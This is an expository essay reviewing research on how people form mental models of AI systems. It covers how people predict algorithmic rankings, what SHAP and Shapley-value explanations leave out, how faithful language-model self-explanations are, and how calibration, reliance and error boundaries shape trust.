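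The main analysis also has a statistical problem, because it allows for some participants being better at the task than others, but not for some algorithms being easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the theory. Testing fifty people on one ranking can show precisely how predictable that ranking is, but it provides evidence about only that ranking. As *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* explains, researchers who want their conclusions to cover new test items as well as new people need a term for the items in the analysis. The number of items matters too, according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*. Most researchers would distrust a study that compared five very different people with five others, but many use too few test items, which is essentially the same mistake.

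If we count algorithms instead of people, five met all the conditions and 20 did not. Those five were also the ones that people predicted best. There are 53,130 ways to choose five algorithms from 25, so if meeting the conditions had nothing to do with predictability, the chance of this result would be 1 in 53,130. The missing term therefore doesn't cast doubt on the main difference, though this calculation can't correct for how the researchers chose the algorithms. The missing term matters more for narrower claims, such as that meeting only two conditions doesn't help, because some combinations of conditions had just two algorithms.

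The paper also reports that the odds of a correct prediction are 6.2 times as high with all three conditions as with none. That number comes from a single coefficient, 1.826, which represents the extra effect of having all three together. The full comparison needs all seven coefficients for the conditions and their combinations. These add up to 2.19, which makes the ratio e^2.19, or about 9.

Finally, the task was easier than predicting a real feed. Popowski and colleagues think that using only political posts made rankings based on meaning more predictable, since the posts had more in common and their differences stood out. Each pair also included one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. This wide gap hardly matters for likes, because anyone can see that 410 is more than 395. But GPT-4o rated writing quality in steps of 0.1, and few people could reliably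 tell a post rated 0.6 from one rated 0.7. Accuracy would probably be much lower on posts from the middle of the writing-quality ranking.

### Is complexity to blame for poor mental models?

Computational complexity doesn't by itself prevent people from forming a good functional mental model. In the experiment, people could predict a ranking by GPT-4o but not rankings that a spreadsheet could produce. Every algorithm was equally hidden from them, so this is evidence against the idea that hidden workings alone make mental models too simple.

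Behavioural complexity is harder to dismiss. None of the algorithms that failed only on compactness reached 62%, although some used only numbers printed on each post. Participants had difficulty even with contrasting examples and immediate feedback, though they had only about 20 minutes, and people who use a feed for months might do better.

The two kinds of complexity often occur together. The complex algorithms that people predicted well had short descriptions because someone had chosen a familiar concept and instructed or trained a model to imitate it. A company that trains a network to predict clicks or loan defaults starts from an outcome instead, and the network may use any combination of inputs that improves its predictions. One reason to use a large network is that no short rule predicts the outcome well enough. Popowski and colleagues didn't test personalised feeds and used few rankings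 from real platforms. They expect many real rankings to be hard for people to predict because the rankings aren't compact.

The estate agent is better placed than most users to predict the program, because she is familiar with the concept of "what the flat is worth". Her trainee finds the program harder to predict, although it is equally complex for both of them.

A familiar concept isn't enough to predict a system that applies it differently. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the idea "choose as a person would" was obvious and simple, but it predicted GPT-4o's choices badly. The researchers note that newer models may behave more as people expect. If so, people's predictions would improve without anyone learning more about the models.

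### From typical behaviour to rare failures

A person can predict a system's typical behaviour well and still miss all of its failures. Suppose the network that sorts cats from dogs is right on 98 photographs out of 100, and a person predicts its labels by correctly identifying each animal herself. She will be right 98% of the time, and her two mistakes will be on the photographs that the network gets wrong. She predicts that the network will give the same answer she would, so alignment makes her accurate overall but doesn't help her anticipate its errors.

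She also wouldn't easily learn about the errors from experience, because they are as easy to miss as the exceptions to the broker's rule. About 82% of sets of ten photographs would contain no mistakes. Glasgow and colleagues' baseball experiment showed that more frequent mistakes don't necessarily solve the problem.

Popowski and colleagues think people can predict a system's ordinary behaviour without understanding its internals, but often need some understanding of them to detect errors. They don't claim that their theory covers errors. Their example is a feed that favours engagement and moves inappropriate posts down. That description is enough for someone who browses for entertainment, but a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate.

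Some evidence suggests that people can anticipate a machine's mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used pictures designed to fool image classifiers, such as a golden blob that a neural network labels a bagel. They showed 200 people 48 of these pictures, each with the network's label and a label from another picture, and asked which one the network had chosen. People were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, the wrong option was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, and 91% of people still picked its first choice more often than chance.

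People may not have been reasoning about the machine. When the researchers just asked people what each picture showed, with all 48 labels to choose from, the answers matched the network's about as often as when people were told to think like a machine. As with cats and dogs, people could predict the network's label by judging the picture for themselves.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and networks agree. It found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between pictures. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features like colour, which the short list of possible answers made easier. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance.

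Even the more optimistic results concern which mistake a network makes. Zhou and Firestone's participants didn't have to work out whether it had made one. In one experiment with altered handwritten digits, they had to say which wrong digit the network had identified, and couldn't choose the digit they saw themselves. For a person who relies on a system, knowing whether an answer is wrong usually matters more than knowing what kind of mistake it is.

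People who check only a language model's answers to hard questions can miss mistakes. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models did better on questions that people found easier. But making the models larger and training them further to follow instructions didn't produce a range of easy questions on which they made no errors. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but this also gives people fewer chances to learn what the mistakes look like.

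Users often don't get the feedback that participants in the feed experiment had, either. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations with AI systems and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed and said nothing. When the researchers replaced the original answers, from around 2024, with answers from three newer models, there were far fewer failures, but the vast majority were still invisible in this way.

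## Do explanations make the mental model more accurate?

Explanations can make a mental model more accurate if they cover enough of what the system does and people understand them. Many explanations don't meet both conditions, but people who read them often feel that they understand the system anyway.

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation. Soundness is how truthfully each part describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. Telling the estate agent that a roof terrace raises the price is sound but very incomplete. Telling her that the program adds a fixed sum for each of its five inputs covers all the inputs, but is unsound if the program doesn't work that way.

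### Truthful or complete?

Kulesza and colleagues built a program that recommended songs in two steps. It first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and took artists from those users' lists. Then 100 decision trees voted on which songs by those artists the participant would like. The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs with explanations on paper. After each song, they said why they thought the program had picked it.

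The soundest explanations showed four of the 100 trees. A less sound version showed one tree trained to imitate all 100, and the least sound showed a tree with a single feature, such as how danceable the song was. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 5, 10 or 15 of the similar listeners, and included or left out the program's confidence and a flow chart of the whole process.

| Soundness | Completeness | What happened |
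|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best mental models, and the most trust in the explanations |
| Medium | Medium | Most mental models near the bottom |
| High | Low | Mental models among the worst |
| Low | High | Second-best mental models on average, but the three lowest trust ratings |

The researchers scored each mental model by subtracting a person's incorrect statements from their correct ones and rescaling the difference to a range of 0 to 10. Nobody scored above 8.4. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to be the best compromise and the fullest ones to overwhelm people, so both results surprised them.

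Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with the most complete explanations mentioned features the program used 5.5 times on average, compared with 4.3 for the others, and mentioned features it didn't use 4.6 times, compared with 6.3. Soundness made almost no difference to these counts. People with the soundest explanations looked at the flow chart only about half as often as people with the least sound ones, and Kulesza and colleagues suggest they were focused on the complicated trees instead. But one of the two groups with sound explanations never received the flow chart, which could account for the whole difference in how often people looked at it.

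People noticed when an explanation was too simple to be true. One participant with the single-feature version couldn't understand why it kept going back to loudness "and not using energy, or like, anything else". These participants rightly doubted that their explanations were accurate, but wrongly thought that the explanations left a lot out.

Every participant had a sheet listing all the program's inputs, but each assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman had read the sheet several times before she asked whether the program took lyrics into account, and she had to read it again to find out.

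Each group had only four or five people, so the evidence for these patterns is only suggestive. The study also measured what people said about the program, not whether they could predict the next song, so it tested something closer to a structural mental model than a functional one.

### What a post-hoc explanation leaves out

The single tree that imitated 100 others is a post-hoc explanation, an after-the-fact account of a prediction by a model that people can't read directly. Another common kind gives each input a number for its share in one prediction instead of imitating the model. SHAP, a widely used program, calculates these shares as Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together.

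We can illustrate the calculation with the lender's model from earlier, which rejects people with high incomes only if they have both high debt and a short credit history. The output is 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. For a client with a high income, high debt (A) and a short credit history (B), the output is 1. To explain this output, we start from a baseline applicant with the same income but neither A nor B, whose output is 0. We then add A and B one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average each one's changes over the two possible orders.

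The table compares this with an invented points system, which adds 0.5 to an applicant's risk score for high debt and 0.5 for a short history.

| Order | Lender: A adds | Lender: B adds | Points system: A adds | Points system: B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two explanations are identical. Suppose the client asks her broker what would happen if she paid off the debt. The lender's model would return 0 and approve her, but the points system would still return 0.5. A broker who has only the explanation can't tell which answer to give. The broker would naturally take it to mean that debt is half of the problem and the other half would remain, which is true only of the points system.

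The error grows with the number of conditions. If a rejection required *n* conditions at once, each would have a Shapley value of 1/*n*. Someone who read these values as separate effects would expect removing one condition to lower the output from 1 to 1 − 1/*n*. With ten conditions, they would expect 0.9, but the model would return 0.

The Shapley values correctly divide the credit for the rejection, and they add up to the difference between the model's output for the client and the baseline. The explanation is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the interaction between debt and history, which the answer to the client's question depends on.

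Looking at a second applicant can reveal the interaction. If someone has high debt and a long history, the lender's model returns 0 and the Shapley value of the debt is also 0. In the points system, the debt's Shapley value would still be 0.5. A broker who compared the two applicants would see that the effect of debt on the lender's decision depends on something else.

Another remedy is to give people two kinds of explanation at once. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations that compensate for each other, so that people draw fewer false conclusions. For example, the broker's two shares could come with a note that the lender would have approved the client without the debt.

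### Feeling informed

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) let participants compare as many loan applicants as they liked. The researchers trained a model of 100 decision trees to predict, from seven facts about a borrower, whether that person would fall behind on a loan. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of each. A cell was red if that fact had raised the predicted risk and blue if it had lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could load 16 more requests or type in an invented one to see what the model would predict.

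Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 crowd workers did it alone. To test for the illusion of explanatory depth, the researchers asked participants to rate their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
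| After writing down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, such as what range of risk the model would predict for a certain borrower. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people working alone averaged 2.66, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. After seeing these results, the crowd workers rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any explanations.

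The explanations clearly made people feel better informed than they were. It is less clear whether they helped, because everyone who took the test had seen them. With the moderator present, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to write an explanation, as in the original research on the illusion. The crowd workers, who spent less time on every task, hardly changed their ratings until they saw their test results. Some of the final drop in ratings may have been disappointment with a hard test.

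Six of the moderated participants thought aloud. All six noticed that some inputs interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much this mattered. One decided that credit history affected the prediction regardless of the other inputs, then loaded more requests and found an exception. Some participants remembered fragments such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" and missed that another input, such as gender, also played a part. They understood the explanation of each request but couldn't tell how far it applied to other requests.

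Chromik and colleagues note that an earlier user study found a similar difficulty with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's answer. If a map highlights a dog's ears, a person still has to guess whether the classifier responded to their shape or colour, and whether ears will matter in the next picture.

Training people in machine learning doesn't solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists each use one of two tools on a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. The tools were SHAP and one that drew the curves of a generalized additive model, like those in COGAM's charts.

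The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the recorded age of one in ten high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes at age 38, and the charts showed a spike there. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed that something was wrong. Only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same kind of federal job.

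On average, participants found between two and three of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant noticed the spike at 38 and concluded, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The participant used the explanation to justify a suspicious result instead of investigating it. Others trusted SHAP because it was popular and anyone could download it.

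Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about what the scores in the charts stood for. Only 5.6% could describe the scores accurately for a single prediction. More than half didn't understand them at all, and many mistook them for the model's predictions. About two-thirds still rated the model as ready for use.

Half of the participants saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations. They were also about as willing to deploy the model as the participants who saw the real charts. More experienced data scientists read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to approve the model.

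### Should the model itself be readable?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should use models they can read instead of relying on post-hoc explanations when a lot is at stake. Her main reason, as Kaur and colleagues summarise it, is that a post-hoc explanation may not faithfully represent what the model does. If an explanation matched the model on every input, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader doesn't know where.

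With a readable model, people don't have to guess how a change would affect the prediction. A broker who could read the rule "reject if debt is high and history is short" would know what paying off the debt would do. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, participants who had the generalized additive model, whose curves are the model itself, read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP. The two tools explained different models, so the comparison wasn't perfectly fair.

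Readable models can predict about as well as black boxes, depending on the data, although a common objection is that they predict less well. In Kaur and colleagues' census data, the readable model was right 90.7% of the time and the black box 90.4%. A readable rule is much harder to write for photographs, because a single pixel, unlike age or education, means nothing on its own.

Rudin's argument is about whether people have a true account of the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* examined whether people make good use of such an account, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that was either a visible formula or a black box, and had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

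The researchers set up the models to all give the same rounded price for nearly every flat in the test, so any difference in how people behaved on those flats came from how the model looked to them, not what it predicted.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats. For each of 12 more, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. A second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices closer to the American average. In both, people who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. They only had to remember about $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

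People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments. Seeing how a model works improved people's functional mental models only when the formula had few inputs.

Predicting the model's prices more accurately didn't lead people to use the model more. The researchers had expected people with the visible two-input model to stay closer to its prices than people with the eight-input black box, but found no significant difference. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by copying the model's price than by adjusting it.

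The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured this in another way. Participants priced every flat themselves before they heard about the model, and could then revise their prices. The researchers calculated the weight of advice,

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's price and *u*₂ is the revised estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model's price of $1,200,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. It didn't differ significantly between the visible two-input model and the eight-input black box. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers called the black box a model or a human expert.

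### The flat with three bathrooms

The most surprising result was that, in the first two experiments, people who could see the model's formula corrected a badly wrong price less than people with a black box did. The price was for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to make the model fail. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this flat $700,000 higher than a flat of the same size with one bathroom, a difference no sensible buyer would pay.

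An invented flat has no sale price, so the researchers couldn't calculate exactly how wrong people's estimates were. But they also used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced too. People who could see the model's formula made worse estimates of the real flat's price, and people who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

People with a black box had a less accurate mental model of it. They seem to have assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, as a person would, so they expected a lower price than it gave. This wrong guess stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate, and may have pulled it down towards a sensible price. People who knew the formula could correctly work out the model's high price, and seeing that guess on the screen may have kept their own estimates close to it.

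That can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw the formula still corrected less of the error in the fourth experiment, where none of the 800 participants had to guess the model's prediction. The researchers also suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. This would also explain why the difference disappeared in the third experiment, where everyone had looked at the flats before they saw a model.

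The fourth experiment tested this idea by showing half of the participants a message in red text about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. The message improved people's estimates and essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. For an even more unusual flat, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, a small difference remained but was not statistically significant.

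The message doesn't show why the formula had made people do worse. A warning to allow for the layout should help whether the formula overwhelmed people or led them to accept the high price because they could see where it came from. The formula doesn't seem long enough to overwhelm people, though, since everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-input model.

These results are compatible with Rudin's argument. The researchers designed the strange flats by reading the formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, and they point out that a black box would have taken far more work to test. Someone with time to study a readable model can find where it goes wrong in this way. The participants had only a few minutes and no training, and their task was to estimate a price, so they used the formula mainly to follow the arithmetic. The experiments also covered only one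 kind of model and one task, and an experienced estate agent might have recognised that the third bathroom was implausible.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than Shapley values. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether these explanations help people predict what the model will answer next. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

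Counterfactual simulatability measures whether people can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to changed versions of the question. In one study, the models' explanations often led people to expect the wrong answers. How plausible an explanation sounded was unrelated to how well it helped people predict the model's other answers.

Later studies are more encouraging. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, participants predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they could read its explanations. When language models did the same task, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted many answers without explanations. It made little difference whether the model being predicted had reasoned step by step before answering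 or had justified its answer afterwards.

The benefit also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news articles, but left much more room for improvement when the model gave medical suggestions. The researchers suggest that the test is better suited to skill-based tasks than to knowledge-based ones.

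*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why an explanation may not be enough to predict a model's answer to a related question. A model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation gives their weights as two grams and one gram. The next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. A reader can tell from the explanation that the model will compare weights, but to predict the answer, they also need to know what weight the model will use for a dollar bill.

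To avoid this problem, Mayne and colleagues used questions that already contained the relevant facts. For example, a model might be given a description of a patient and asked to predict whether the patient had heart disease and explain its answer. The changed question described a similar patient who differed in at most two respects, such as age. The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

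Five other language models predicted each answer to the changed question, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers then calculated the normalized simulatability gain,

(*accuracy with explanation* − *accuracy without*) / (1 − *accuracy without*)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. In plain accuracy, this was an improvement of between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

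A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. Explanations became more useful with model size among the smaller models, but there was no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

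Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading the explanation. One such case involved a car that would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2's answer was to drive on, and its explanation was that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve, although a reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would drive on.

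In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more common when their sex, race or age did. This overall pattern doesn't support reading the example as a sign that the explanations hid a bias. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the facts that mattered most.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* did not use people as predictors. Its weaker and stronger judges gained very different amounts from the same explanations, so we can't use the gains for five language models to estimate how much a doctor or a broker would gain. People also get tired, skim, and bring their own ideas about what a sensible answer would be.

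*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more sceptical. It argues that self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection, since a model can produce a coherent explanation that has little to do with what caused its answer. It also criticises the usual tests of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence of fidelity.

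Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, so this criticism applies to their study. Some of the misleading explanations may have been accurate when the model gave them, and the model may have answered differently on another run. Chance is less likely to be the cause in the dilemma about the car, because Claude Opus 4.5 behaved much like GPT-5.2 there. Random variation also can't easily account for the gains, because it makes answers harder to predict whether or not the predictor has read an explanation.

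The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mean different things by a faithful explanation. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model, so they are testing functional mental models. *From Plausible to Actionable* is about whether the explanation describes the real causes of the answer, which would matter for a structural mental model. An explanation can help an observer predict the model without describing those causes, like the estate agent's belief about bright rooms.

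Asking a model to explain itself can also change its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites research in which models performed worse when prompted to explain themselves. A user who studies a model by asking it for reasons may therefore learn how it behaves when explaining itself, then rely on that knowledge when using it without asking for explanations.

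## When does an inaccurate mental model lead to misplaced trust?

An inaccurate mental model leads to misplaced trust when it is wrong about which of a system's outputs to believe. A person needs some idea of the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong, as well as how often it is right. Average accuracy doesn't show which cases the mistakes are in.

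Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does with an output. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. An inaccurate mental model can cause both, sometimes in the same person.

### Knowing how often and knowing where

Suppose the estate agent's office buys a second program, which predicts whether a flat will sell within a month. It is right about 95% of flats like those it learned from, but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, such as converted warehouses. Two-thirds of the flats are familiar, so overall it is right

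2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.80

or 80% of the time. The agent on her own is right about 75% of flats of either kind. This is how she would do on 300 flats with four different mental models of the program.

| What she believes | What she does | Correct answers | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is right 80% of the time | Accepts everything | 240 (80%) | 60 | 0 |
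| It fails on unfamiliar flats | Overrides it on those | 265 (88.3%) | 10 | 50 |
| It fails on familiar flats | Overrides it on those | 200 (66.7%) | 50 | 190 |
| It is useless | Overrides it on everything | 225 (75%) | 0 | 240 |

The belief in the first row is true, and if it is all she knows, her best strategy is to accept every prediction. Overriding a random fifth of them to be careful would lower her score to 79%.

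An agent who holds the belief in the third row does worse than she would with no program. The mistake is easy to make, because an agent who is confident about ordinary flats but unsure about warehouses will want help with warehouses, where the program does no better than a coin flip.

Even the agent who knows the error boundary accepts ten wrong outputs and rejects 50 right ones, because she can't tell which of the unfamiliar flats the program got right. A researcher who counted only how often she agreed with the program would rank her below the agent who accepts everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against using agreement as a measure because people can score well with an accurate system just by accepting its outputs.

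In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from a system that combined several kinds of input and was right in 75% of trials. Some saw only the overall advice, and others also saw separate advice from each kind of input, explanations, or both. The share of trials in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. Someone who accepted everything would have scored 75%, so people could raise their score just by following the advice more often. The additions only made them do that, and didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

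### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested what makes an error boundary easy to learn. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, which workers could accept, or they could press a "compute" button to get the right answer.

Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average only when

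4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 0.8. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects for themselves. They could earn money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to override Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue circles. She learned to override Marvin on those too, made a mistake on another small red one, and finally worked out that the colour didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came in the first half of the game.

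Her early belief covered too few cases, so she accepted wrong answers. A worker who distrusted Marvin on all small shapes would instead have rejected right answers about small squares.

Workers earned more when a single combination of features, such as red squares, described Marvin's errors than when it took two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. But for a given number of visible features, workers did better when the combination named more of them, although this makes the description longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors being more specific.

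The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In three conditions, Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted a description and right about all others. Workers' choices improved with practice in all three, although they found the less consistent patterns harder. In a fourth condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%.

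The fourth condition also gave workers less reason to learn. Accepting Marvin's answer about an object outside the description was worth 4 cents in the other conditions, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent here. Some workers may have pressed "compute" because it was safe and cost them almost nothing. Each condition had only 25 workers. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude careless workers, which may have removed some who tried to learn and failed.

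A real system's errors can look inconsistent to someone who can't see all of its inputs. If the agent's program fails on flats with poor energy ratings and her screen doesn't show the ratings, its mistakes will seem random to her. Bansal and colleagues recommend choosing systems with simple and consistent error boundaries, even if they are slightly less accurate. This advice is sensible, but it is based on a game with coloured shapes, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of errors.

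### When an update moves the error boundary

An update that makes a system more accurate can make its users' decisions less accurate. Suppose a new version of the agent's program is right for 90% of familiar flats and 95% of unfamiliar ones. Nobody tells the agent what changed, so she keeps accepting its answers about familiar flats and overriding its answers about unfamiliar ones.

| | Old version | New version |
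|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 80% | 91.7% |
| Agent who overrides on unfamiliar flats | 88.3% | 85% |
| Agent who has learned the new error boundary | 88.3% | 91.7% |

Out of 300 flats, she now gets ten more wrong than before, because the program makes ten more mistakes on the familiar flats, where she trusts it. She also misses 20 correct answers she could have had by trusting it on the unfamiliar flats. Her outdated belief makes her rely on the program too much for familiar flats and too little for unfamiliar ones.

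Bansal and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, updating to a more accurate system could hurt the performance of people working with it. They measure an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the agent's new program repeats all the old mistakes on familiar flats, adds ten more, and loses no correct answers on unfamiliar ones, the share is 230 out of 240, or about 96%, but the agent could still do worse than before.

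*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) treats a user's mental model as a belief about which inputs to trust the system on, and examines how developers can update the system without making that belief wrong. One method is to train the new version with a penalty for errors on inputs the old version got right. This may reduce the new version's accuracy.

### What language models know and what users think they know

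Players found out after every round whether they had been right to trust Marvin. People who ask a language model a question often don't find out whether the answer was right, so they have to judge it by how it reads.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. In its two main experiments, 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

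The calibration gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's actual accuracy. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and calculated

the sum over all groups of (*n* / *N*) × |*c* − *a*|

where *n* is the number of answers in a group, *N* is the total number of answers, *c* is the average confidence in the group and *a* is the share of its answers that were right.

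The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The agent's sales program shows why both calibration and AUC are necessary. If she says "80%" about every flat, her calibration is perfect but her AUC is 0.5, counting ties as half. If she says "95%" about familiar flats and "50%" about unfamiliar ones, her calibration is still perfect and her AUC is 0.81. These were the results for the language models.

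| Model and questions | Answers that were right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. They were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right.

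Some of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover high and low model confidence roughly evenly, although the models rarely had very low confidence on the full set of multiple-choice questions. A participant who expected the model to do as well as usual would therefore have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. This choice can't explain the discrimination gap as easily, because that gap compares people and models on the same questions.

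In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in one that was worded as sure. They were also more confident when explanations were longer. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of certainty.

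Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues then used only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence to estimate what would have happened if the wording had always matched. Both gaps narrowed. A chatbot would need access to its own probabilities to match its wording to its confidence, and asking it how confident it is may not be a good substitute. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reports that both people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia.

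But better beliefs about the answers didn't lead to better decisions. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve participants' accuracy, because few of them knew enough to find a better answer.

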